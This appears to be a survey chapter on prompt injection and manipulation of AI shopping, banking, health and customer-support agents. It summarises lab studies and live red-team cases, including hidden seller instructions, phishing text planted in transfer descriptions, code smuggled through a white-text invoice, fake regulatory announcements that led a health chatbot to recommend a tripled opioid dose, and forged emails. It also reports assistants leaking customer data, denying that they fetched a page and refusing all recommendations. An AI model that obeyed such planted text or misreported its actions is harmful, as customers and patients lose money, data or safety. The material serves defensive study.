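Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Meta's Llama-2 a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and a request from a customer who wanted an affordable one. They then added a string of text to the description of a $199 machine that the model almost never recommended. A program found the string, which looks like gibberish to a person, by starting from meaningless placeholders and swapping pieces, guided by the model's internals, until the model tended to list that machine first.

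The machine reached the top of the list after 100 rounds of this search. In 200 runs with the optimised text, it usually came first. One answer called it "relatively inexpensive", although the catalogue included a coffee maker for $29.

However, the catalogue was in the same order every time. When the researchers shuffled it, the text improved the machine's rank in about 40 percent of runs and made no difference in most of the others. For a second machine, which cost $89 and usually came second, the text lowered its rank about as often as it raised it when the catalogue was shuffled. When the researchers also shuffled the catalogue while searching for the text, they found text that worked in any order.

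Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested an attack that requires no access to the model's internals. They put up web pages for invented cameras, hid text addressed to the assistant on some of them, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot for a recommendation. Without hidden text, Bing recommended both of two comparable cameras every time. With hidden text on one page, it recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, so the attack worked by reducing recommendations of the rival. In a test against real cameras from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, hidden text raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0 to 59.4 percent. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9 percent.

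The researchers had to tell Bing to search their own site because its pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. The figures therefore apply only to cases where a hostile page has already reached the assistant.

Companies have since replaced these models. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, September 2026) reported how newer ones respond to a plain instruction in product text to promote an item. The results depended heavily on which company made the model. Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus followed the instruction in 3.3 to 4.4 percent of 90 scenarios, while xAI's Grok models followed it in 52.2 and 58.9 percent.

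### When every seller manipulates

If hidden text wins customers, competitors will want to use it too. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity, another search chatbot, to choose among four products and varied how many of the sellers used hidden text. A seller that wasn't using it gained by starting, no matter how many others already did. Yet when all four used it, the chatbots recommended each of them less often than when none did.

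This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does. Suppose there are *n* sellers, of whom *k* manipulate. Write *M*(*k*) for the share of answers that recommend a given manipulator and *H*(*k*) for the share that recommend a given honest seller. The dilemma exists if

*M*(*k* + 1) > *H*(*k*) for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, and *M*(*n*) < *H*(0).

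In an invented example, four honest sellers each appear in 60 percent of answers, which can name several products. The first seller to manipulate the answers rises to 90 percent. Once three have done so, the last honest seller appears in only 5 percent and can reach 40 percent by copying them. All four then appear in 40 percent, and any one of them that stopped would fall back to 5 percent.

If every answer named exactly one product, four equal sellers would get 25 percent each whether all of them manipulated the assistant or none did. All four can lose only because the assistant recommends fewer products, or none. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models behind Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks. This protects the customer from a bad purchase, but she doesn't get the help she asked for.

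An assistant could end the dilemma by dropping any seller it catches manipulating, which would push *M*(1) below *H*(0). Claude 3 Opus did something similar when choosing between plugins (add-on tools) that fetch news, but only after several plugins had made hostile claims about themselves or their rivals. It then went back to a neutral plugin or chose none. This came too late to end the dilemma, because a lone manipulator could still win.

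Punishing whoever hidden text promotes could also backfire, because a seller could plant text praising a rival to get it punished. Nestaas and colleagues got Bing to favour one news site by hiding text on an unrelated page, though at most a quarter of the attempts succeeded.

### Position, badges and wording

Even without an attack, an agent's choice depends partly on things that have little to do with the product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They used real Amazon listings from eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines, and created 500 random variations of each category. They varied position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews independently to measure the effect of each.

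They fitted a standard model of choice in which each product *j* has a score *U<sub>j</sub>*, and the agent picks it with probability

*P*(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*U<sub>k</sub>*).

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.060 to the score, while the price contributes −1.623 × ln(price). A seller who gets the badge could therefore multiply the price by exp(1.060 / 1.623), or about 1.92, and sell just as often.

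| Product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that the badge offsets | 92% | 65% | 138% |

Position also affected the agents' choices. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column and Claude the middle two columns. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

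To test the effect of wording, Allouah and colleagues told a language model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most of the rewrites had no clear effect, but in 6 of the 24 combinations of product and model the share rose significantly, by up to 23.6 points. Customers lose nothing from such a rewrite if the product is as good as its rivals, but a seller of a worse product can use the same technique.

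### Persuasion and orders in one market

Microsoft researchers compared marketing tricks with hostile instructions in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. It did well only if it found a business that met every requirement at a low price.

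Each business's description was either honest or contained one of five manipulations. Three were familiar from human marketing: invented awards, invented popularity, and scare stories about competitors. The other two were prompt injections. One was a direct order to choose the business, and the other described a fake emergency that ruled out its rivals.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of the five manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, though the fake emergency had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. The older GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. Invented awards and popularity also worked on the small models.

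Even without hostile text, all the models favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever taking the third. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to manipulate with words, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A dishonest business could exploit this by using a fast server to get its offer in first.

Shops can also change the basket or the price after the agent has chosen. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) found Claude 4.5 Sonnet vulnerable to items added to its cart and, far more often, to price changes before checkout. In these cases the agent appears to be making normal progress, so it has to detect the change and stop.

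Persuasive text can influence an agent more when the agent encounters it repeatedly. In *AgentLAB* (2026), such text in both the search results and the product pages steered a thrifty shopping agent towards products two to three times as expensive. In one example, the agent bought a $49.99 shirt although it had seen one for $13.71.

### A bank account in a test environment

An agent with access to a bank account can lose money without buying anything. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents in simulated services, including a bank with 11 tools. The bank has 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 9 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal gives 144 test cases. The researchers put the hostile text where a stranger could plausibly have written it, such as in a file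 the agent has to read.

Ordinary software checks whether the attack succeeded by comparing the state of the account before and after and looking for the attacker's payment. A language model is not used as the judge because it might follow the same hostile text. The software also checks whether the agent completed the user's task, because otherwise an agent that does nothing would look perfectly safe.

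Across all four simulated services, attacks succeeded in fewer than 25 percent of cases against the best-performing agents. Adding a separate detector lowered this to 8 percent. Only 144 of the 629 cases involved banking, so the rate for banking alone may differ. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones were often unable to complete the attacker's task.

The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and the main comparison used a single stock attack text. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that a newer model could pass such a test and still be fooled by a less familiar attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) therefore uses a language model to study why an attack on the banking agent failed and to adapt the next one.

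*AutoDojo* also labels 11 of the 16 banking tasks "param-open", presumably because the user leaves some detail for the agent to find. When a customer asks an agent to pay a bill, the agent has to get the amount and the account number from the bill. It can't ignore everything in the file, so it has to distinguish a payee the customer would accept from one she wouldn't.

### Valid signatures on a manipulated purchase

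Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases by agents. The customer signs a statement of what she wants, the shop signs the basket, and her wallet signs the payment. These digital signatures let everyone verify that nobody altered the order afterwards. They don't cover the agent's reasons for choosing the product, which *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) includes in the "unsigned context" behind the signed documents. Louck and colleagues quote AP2's security document, which calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and focuses on limiting the damage instead.

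Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When one product's description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and it never did so without the instruction. In six of the ten, the choice clearly contradicted the request. In a separate test, a dishonest user obtained other customers' data in two of ten attempts. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 6 to 51 percent.

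Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test on Google's published sample code without modifying it. All the hostile text came from the shop.

| Effect of the shop's text | Kind of text | Gemini model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another customer's payment method | Instruction | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| The agent puts together a basket the customer didn't ask for | Instruction | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
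| The agent picks a more expensive product | False claim about stock or a newer model | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

The first two figures come from a third round of rewording. The first round gave 32 and 14 percent on the same model, so a company that stopped testing there would have underestimated both risks by about two thirds or more.

The 90 percent figure also reflects a flaw outside the model. The sample wallet accepts any email address the agent supplies. A wallet that checked who was logged in would not release another customer's details. Google accepted the report as a bug of moderate severity.

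The problem with the false claims is harder to fix. For instance, the shop says that the cheaper product has been discontinued and that the more expensive one replaces it. The agent then buys a real product at its displayed price, so the signed basket contains no error to detect. On this test, the 17 Google models failed between 23.3 and 73.3 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed 41.1 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 failed only 1.2 percent of the time, because it checked with the shop or suggested a third product.

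Louck and colleagues also tried four such claims on Google's own consumer assistant. When they pasted the strongest one into the chat, the assistant still recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When it fetched a web page containing the same claim, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve. The weakest of the four worked in seven of twelve trials, and a page with no claim never changed the recommendation. Although the samples are small, the large contrast suggests that testers who only paste hostile text into a chat will miss the problem.

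### Where persuasion turns into injection

A seller has no right to give orders to a customer's agent, so any instruction to the agent in a product description is illegitimate. A claim about the product can be legitimate, because sellers are supposed to provide information and the agent needs it to choose.

| Text in the listing | Gives an order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rewrite | No | Average gain of 2.7 to 5.6 points in market share (Allouah and colleagues) |
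| Invented awards or popularity | No | Little effect on leading models, more on small ones (Bansal and colleagues) |
| False claim that a pricier product replaces a cheaper one | No | 71.8% success across 27 models (Louck and colleagues) |
| Order to promote the product | Yes | 3 to 4% on recent Claude Opus models, 52 to 59% on Grok (Louck and colleagues) |

The honest rewrite isn't adversarial text, as long as it doesn't lead the customer to a worse product. Whether the false claim counts as adversarial depends, as with scam pages, on whether the seller wrote it for agents or for people. Nestaas and colleagues describe another unclear case. Models favour pages whose wording matches the customer's request, and search engines have long encouraged sellers to write that way.

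Training a model to distrust instructions won't necessarily make it doubt false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the hostile instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios but accepted the false claim in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the reverse pattern. It obeyed the instruction to look up another customer's details 90 percent of the time but accepted false stock claims 23.3 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any Google model tested.

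False claims about the transaction worked even more often. Louck and colleagues had shops state as fact that the payment should go to a different recipient, and the 27 models put that recipient in the basket in 634 of at most 648 attempts. A list of approved recipients, which one of AP2's two sample agents already uses, would have blocked all 634.

One objection is that agents are often right to believe a shop about its own stock. A human assistant who read that a product had been discontinued would probably also suggest its replacement, and Louck and colleagues didn't test people. The comparison pages contained no stock claim, so they can't show whether a model that resists false claims would also disregard true ones. Testing models on both true and false notices would settle this. If Claude Opus 5 checked both kinds with the shop, its low failure rate would reflect good judgement, not just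 general suspicion.

### Simulated shops and real ones

Several features of these experiments probably exaggerate the risk. Most of the experiments, like the medical ones, don't require the attacker to get a page found, though scam shops do turn up in real chatbot answers. Invented brands have no reputation against which a model could check a false claim. Most tests also leave out the customer's look at the total before paying, the bank's fraud checks and the right to return a product.

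Part of a measured effect may come from the test's design. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, found that models favour options listed early, so in a test with a fixed order, that preference can look like the effect of the seller's text. An honest rewrite of a page can also change its rank, so *SafeGEO* (2026) compares each of its 22 manipulations with a truthful rewrite in the same format.

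The tests also understate the risk in other ways. Real sellers can adjust their text for months while watching their sales, and experimenting is cheap. Louck and colleagues ran 1,440 scenarios on eight models for $7.35. The agents in Magentic Marketplace didn't learn from earlier deals, so no business could improve its tricks. The mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built had no product pages, where a seller has the most room to persuade. Newer tests cover more of the process. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), for example, follows an agent from search to checkout and has it read reviews before deciding.

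Simulated sellers may also be poor at cheating. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a selling agent earned 33.8 when told to press for profit and 57.5 under its standard instructions. The test used only three customer profiles, with two runs each. When the researchers repeated the cases where a safeguard had helped most, some of the effects shrank or reversed. A safeguard may therefore look effective in one simulated market because the seller was weak or because of chance.

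The loss from a single successful attack may also be small. The agent that bought the $49.99 shirt overspent by at most $36.28, and less if the shirt was better than the cheap one. A diverted bank payment could cost far more, but the customer would probably notice it and complain. A shopper has little reason to question a shirt that arrives on time at the price she was shown, so a shop could repeat the small loss across many customers before anyone investigated.

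## Security tests of chatbots already in service

Outside researchers have to attack a live product to test a chatbot together with its operator's filters, login and staff. They usually work from their own accounts and make only a few attempts, so they can show that an attack is possible but can rarely measure how often it would work. In the cases that follow, no tester reported harm to a real customer or patient.

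### A two-cent transfer at bunq

The digital bank bunq, which has more than 20 million customers, offers an assistant in its app that answers questions about a customer's transactions. Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, found that a stranger could make this assistant produce phishing messages (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*). The attacker sends the customer €0.02 and puts hostile text in the description of the transfer. When the customer later asks the assistant for her recent transactions, the model reads the text and follows it.

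In the demonstration, the assistant displayed a message asking the customer to confirm her login, as if the bank required it. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention her real transactions, which the assistant had just read. A phishing email with the same request would come from an outside address and would probably be vague about her account.

The bank's existing guardrails caught a crude attack with high confidence but missed a careful one. The careful attack looked like an ordinary transfer description and became harmful only when the model processed it with the rest of its input.

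The demonstration ended with the phishing message. To profit, an attacker would still have had to collect the login details, get past any further checks and move the money out. Vissers and Van hamme call the test a "controlled demonstration" and don't specify whether it ran in the live app or on a copy. They also don't report how many attempts they made, how often the attack worked or whether a customer would have believed the message.

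Blue41 and bunq discussed keeping transfer descriptions out of the context when a question doesn't need them, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting the links the assistant may show, and watching for unusual answers. They then checked together that the bank's changes worked. The write-up omits which changes bunq made, so other banks can't learn from it which ones were enough. It also quotes nobody from bunq, so Blue41 is the only source for the bank's response.

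A later version of Blue41's page replaces the bank's name with "a leading European bank", so a customer who reads only that version can't tell whether her own bank had the problem. The later version also has a minor discrepancy in the size of the transfer, which is €0.01 in the picture caption but still €0.02 in the text.

### Code in an invoice

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more serious flaw at an unnamed business bank. The bank's chatbot could read customer data and take actions such as adding a payee. A researcher had opened it to find a transaction in Positive Security's own account and began to experiment. Within two minutes, the bank's web page was running code that the researcher had typed into the chat.

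This kind of flaw, called *cross-site scripting* (XSS), is much older than chatbots. A website with this flaw displays untrusted text without making sure the browser treats it only as text. If the text contains code, the browser runs it as though the website's owner had written it, with the access of whoever is logged in. At this bank, the untrusted text was the chatbot's answer, so anyone who could get the model to include code in an answer could run that code in the customer's browser. A filter blocked one well-known form of such code but let a rarer one through.

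At first, this only let users attack themselves. The researchers then tried two ways a stranger could deliver the code.

One attack used a PDF invoice with white text on a white background. When the customer uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee named in it, code in the invoice ran and took over her *session*, the period in which the bank treats her browser as logged in. The invoice also contained a request that influenced how the chatbot worded its answer. Blunt orders tended to set off the bank's safeguards, but a polite request with a plausible reason did not.

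The other route was the payment reference, which the researchers tested with two transfers of one cent each. European payment references are short and can't contain some of the characters that such code needs. These limits are normally enough to protect a web page, but a language model weakens the protection because it can rebuild code from text that the payment system accepts. In the demonstration, the code ran when the customer asked for the month's transactions.

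The transfer demonstration is weaker evidence than the invoice. The researchers were using a live banking system and didn't want to send many suspicious transfers, so they repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own prompt, which no real customer would do. They showed that the hostile code could arrive through payment references, but not that references alone would trigger it.

In both demonstrations, the code only read the logged-in user's email address and sent it to an outside server. It could have made other requests in the user's name. According to Positive Security, only the bank's second login check, such as a passcode sent to a phone, would have prevented the code from emptying the account. The researchers didn't try to get past that check. They also did not establish whether the code would run on an employee's screen, although the bank's system had forwarded one of their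 conversations to a member of staff.

The bank fixed the flaw within three days. Positive Security reported it on 13 July 2026 and heard nothing until it sent a reminder on the afternoon of 15 July. The bank replied nine minutes later and announced a fix about two and a half hours after that. In a quick retest, the chatbot's answers always seemed to appear as plain text. The bank had initially said that users could exploit the flaw only against themselves, which was true of the first version of the attack but not of the one using an invoice.

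The bank could fix this quickly because the worst part of the problem was in its web page. Web developers have long known how to display untrusted text safely, so the bank could correct the page without changing the chatbot. But a payment reference can still influence what the chatbot tells a customer. A phishing message like the one at bunq contains no code, so the corrected page would still display it. Positive Security doesn't report whether this bank's chatbot would write such a message.

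### A false dose in a note for the doctor

Doctronic, a US company, offers a free health chatbot that anyone can use anonymously. Users can also pay for a video visit with a doctor. Mindgard, a London company that sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, tested the public chatbot in January 2026 and published the results in March as *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*.

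In this test, the attacker was the user. Mindgard's testers first got the chatbot to reveal about sixty pages of its hidden instructions. Its training data ended in June 2024, so they gave it invented announcements from health authorities, supposedly issued later, and it accepted them as updates. It then claimed that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, and it recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal. It also produced instructions for making the drug, though Mindgard lacked the expertise to judge whether they would work.

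The most important finding concerned OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. An announcement from an invented regulator raised the standard starting dose to 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual amount. A tester then posed as a man with chronic back pain and asked only for the standard dose. When a user requests a video visit, the chatbot writes a clinical summary for the doctor to read beforehand, and in this test the summary recommended the tripled dose. It presented the dose as the AI's own assessment, so a doctor would have had less reason to suspect that the patient was seeking more opioids.

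The false dose also persisted after the conversation ended, because the service saved the summary and added it to the system prompt of the same user's later chats as medical history. Text from a user's message therefore reappeared in the part of the context that developers train models to trust most. The companies that planted praise for themselves in assistants' memories relied on a similar weakness, but here the user planted the text in her own record.

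Mindgard didn't try to obtain any drugs or interfere with a real consultation, so the test doesn't show what a doctor would have done with the note. Mindgard points out that US doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person. A tripled opioid dose is also fairly conspicuous. A doctor might more easily miss a smaller change to a less familiar drug, particularly because the chatbot's instructions promised an appointment within 10 to 15 minutes of booking.

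Matt Pavelle, co-chief executive of Doctronic, told Axios that a licensed doctor reviews every prescription before the company authorises it. *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that he also said all of the company's programmes exclude controlled substances (drugs that US law restricts because of the risk of abuse), even if a note recommends them. If this is accurate, the tripled dose could have misled a doctor but could not have led to a prescription through Doctronic.

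Pavelle gave a longer answer in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*. He argued that Mindgard had got a chatbot to produce unsafe text in a single session, which is a known property of language models, and that this text couldn't authorise a prescription or affect other users. Mindgard's evidence is consistent with his claim about other users, since the false dose reappeared only in the account used to plant it. But the saved summary contradicts his claim that the unsafe text was limited to a single session.

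It is unclear whether Doctronic fixed the problem. Mindgard contacted the company and sent a full report on 23 January. Two days later, it received an automated message that the support desk had closed the case. Mindgard objected, and the desk closed it again. When the findings became public in March, the testers told Axios that the flaws were still there.

### What Utah's refill bot can and can't do

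Doctronic also runs a pilot programme in Utah in which an AI system renews prescriptions. News coverage often confused the pilot with the chatbot Mindgard tested. Axios referred to "a bot that prescribes meds" in its headline, but explained in the article that the testers used the public chatbot.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's rules. The parties signed it in October 2025, and it runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

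| | Public chatbot, which Mindgard tested | Utah refill pilot, which it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| User | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | A Utah resident who has proved her identity |
| Where the drug and dose come from | The conversation | A photo of the label, checked against a prescription database |
| What the system can do | Give advice, write a summary for a doctor | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days |
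| Drugs | Any that the user brings up | A list of about 190, with no controlled substances |
| Changes to the dose | It can suggest them | Not allowed |

A patient in the pilot first proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name on the label to her identity and looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, a US prescription network. If the network has a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in her health, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also send it to a doctor.

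This design applies the lesson of the confused deputy. An invented announcement might still convince the model that a higher dose is standard, but the dose on the renewal comes from a record the conversation can't change. Pavelle told MedCity News that the chatbot can't alter the rest of the code, whatever a researcher persuades it to say. This is plausible, since ordinary software can enforce a list of drugs without relying on the model, but it is the company's claim about its own product. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his team couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

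A stranger would have few places to put hostile text in the pilot, because its main inputs are a photo, a prescription record and the patient's own answers. The more likely attacker is a patient who wants a drug she should no longer take. Pavelle jokes that he doubts there is "a large black market for statins", but that is about resale, not danger. The list also includes blood thinners such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding if a patient's circumstances have changed. A patient who conceals a recent bleed could mislead a human doctor too, so the pilot adds risk only if the AI is easier to deceive or asks worse questions.

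How much of this a doctor would catch depends on the phase.

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5 to 10 percent each month |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives a different rule, under which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract's list covers at least nine classes, so that rule would require more than 2,000 early reviews. Under the contract's own rule, common blood-pressure pills might make up much of the first 250, and a rarer drug, such as flecainide for an irregular heartbeat, could enter phase two before a doctor had checked any renewals of it.

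In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused a day later, explaining in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it went out. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described the pilot as still needing a doctor's approval each time.

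TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* presents five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent. So in about 6.5 of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that the doctor wasn't ready to approve. In phase two, the pharmacy would receive those prescriptions before a doctor saw them, and in phase three a doctor would never see most of them.

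An earlier update, on the page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that Doctronic had rated its AI's disagreements with doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk", and that the state had heard of no serious safety incident. However, Doctronic employs the reviewing doctors. They also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so a doctor might have agreed with the AI because it had missed or misunderstood something. In May, the state's AI office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which would provide an independent check on the AI's information.

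These figures don't measure resistance to attack, because the patients were presumably honest. In its update, the state acknowledges that outside testing found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage" but says the guardrails make harm to "typical users" unlikely. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how the pilot handles an attack. The state could test this by letting outside testers with genuine prescriptions try to deceive the chatbot while a doctor stops anything from reaching a pharmacy.

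Utah has since allowed such systems to do more. A second company, August AI, will test renewals of about 148 drugs, and outsiders will evaluate the results, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Nolla Health, a third company, may go beyond renewals. Nolla Health's system will prescribe certain acne medicines, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Patients start with photographs of their skin, so the system has no earlier prescription to compare with its first one.

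### Hidden text on a page about earbuds

For shopping, the widest test of live products is Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*. It began when a client of its author, Andre Alpar, found a stranger's web page about one of the client's products and wanted to know whether the page could control what assistants tell customers. Alpar's team made up a brand of wireless earbuds and published a fake review page for each of twelve assistants. Each page contained an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and add a unique tag to the answer. It also contained a visible, unsupported complaint that the battery fails after three months.

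On 10 and 11 June 2026, the team pasted each link into the matching assistant and asked what a buyer should know. It used the web server's log, not the assistants' statements, to determine which of them had read the page.

| Assistant | Hidden instruction | Battery complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Obeyed | Repeated as fact |
| Gemini, Qwen, ERNIE | Not obeyed | Repeated as fact |
| Claude, Grok, Kimi | Refused, with a warning to the user | Repeated with doubts |
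| DeepSeek | Not obeyed | Repeated with doubts |
| Perplexity | Not obeyed | Appeared only in its suggested follow-up questions |
| ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI | Never fetched the page | Never saw it |

Three of the twelve assistants never read the instruction, so it is fairer to say that one of nine obeyed. Mistral's answer was less misleading than "obeyed" suggests, because it summarised the review accurately, including the battery trouble, before adding a note that called the earbuds the best available. A shopper who read the whole answer would have noticed the contradiction.

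Eleven of the assistants had only one run each, which is too few to call any of them safe. If eight assistants each followed hostile text one time in ten, there would still be a 43 percent chance that all eight passed a single trial each. Grok detected the trick here, but two Grok models failed more than half the time in the test by Louck and colleagues. A model with that failure rate would still pass a single trial more than 40 percent of the time.

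The team made the hidden line obvious on purpose, and a real seller would presumably write something subtler, so the test shows how the assistants handle an easy attack. The team didn't inform the companies beforehand, and the write-up includes no reply from them and no fix.

The battery complaint may matter more to ordinary shoppers. Four of the eight assistants that answered from the page repeated it as fact, although it came from an anonymous review of a made-up brand. A rival could write such a complaint, and filters that look for planted instructions wouldn't block it. An assistant might compare a complaint about a real brand with other reviews, which it couldn't do here.

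Two assistants gave bad answers without being fooled. Meta AI wrote a buying guide for earbuds it had never read about, and Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name from another maker. Perplexity fetched the page twice but denied it both times. A shopper couldn't have detected these ordinary errors without the server log.

The results don't carry over to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which was not one of the twelve. The test used pages on the open web, where anyone can publish. An assistant inside a shop can work largely from listings and reviews on the shop's own site, so the shop can search them for hidden text and ban sellers who use it. But customers there are closer to buying. A comparable test of Rufus would need a seller's account and a listing that real customers might find, so it would be hard to run without Amazon's consent.

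### Support chatbots that trust the wrong person

Customer service chatbots often have more power than shopping assistants because they can access a customer's account. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing them and earned more than $50,000 in *bug bounties*, payments companies make to outsiders who report flaws. He presented the results at DEF CON 34, a security conference in Las Vegas. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the methods but names almost none of the companies.

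Many of the attacks exploited how a chatbot identifies users. Some support chatbots also answer email, and several accepted the sender's address as proof of identity, although anyone can forge one. In one case, a forged email with a simple instruction made a chatbot send a customer a phishing message from the company's real support address. In others, the chatbot looked up a customer's data and sent it to the attacker. If such a chatbot can also move money, a stranger could use the same weakness to order a payment.

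It is debatable how much of this counts as fooling a language model. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, points out that a chatbot with no prompt injection problem can still be misused if nobody checks who is asking. In one case, the testers took over an account without using any hostile text, by guessing the last four digits of a customer's social security number on an automated phone line. Better models wouldn't prevent such attacks, but an ordinary login would stop many of them.

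Other attacks depended on the model. Some support chatbots answer from pages on the company's website, and the software that collects those pages may not distinguish official policy from visitors' comments. The testers posted a comment about a discount code that didn't exist, and the chatbot later cited the comment as a company source. The write-up calls this poisoning, but deleting the comment and refreshing the collection should fix the problem.

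The testers also tried to fool the employees who approve a chatbot's actions. An email can contain text that the model reads but the employee's screen doesn't show, so the employee may approve a request without seeing what prompted it. In another method, the attacker's email imitates an earlier exchange in which the support team already agreed to the request. The write-up gives the example of a $4,200 refund, though it isn't clear that a company paid one. These attacks suggest that human approval, a common safeguard, works only if the employee sees the same text as the model.

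The bounties are fairly good evidence that the flaws were real, since a company has little reason to pay for a report it can't confirm. But Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't state how many companies paid, how many chatbots they tested without success or which flaws remain. Google's Chrome programme marked one report "Won't Fix". In that report, hidden text in an email could make Chrome's built-in assistant leak a code when the user asked for help with a reply.

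In 2025, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, extracted complete customer records from its own replica of a support agent used by the consultancy McKinsey. The replica was built with Microsoft's tools and connected to test data, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, so no McKinsey client was exposed. The result may not apply to McKinsey's own agent, which might have had protections that the replica lacked.

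Microsoft paid $8,000 for the report. The testers' own notes, *Pwn the Enterprise*, list the flaw as fixed and the injection they used as no longer working. The second claim is narrower, because a differently worded injection might still work.

### The tests that nobody publishes

Blue41 concludes in its write-up that banks should monitor how their agents behave, which is the service it sells. Mindgard and Zenity also sell security, and Intigriti runs bug bounty programmes for companies. Search Engine World has a different interest because it advises brands worried about what assistants tell shoppers.

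A security company's commercial interest is more likely to affect how it describes a flaw and which tests it publishes than whether the flaw is real. The bank whose chatbot Positive Security tested deployed a fix, and Pavelle accepted that Mindgard had got the chatbot to produce unsafe text. But a security company gains little from announcing that it spent a week on a bank's chatbot and found nothing. Operators have the opposite interest, since a bank that isn't named in a report avoids awkward questions from customers.

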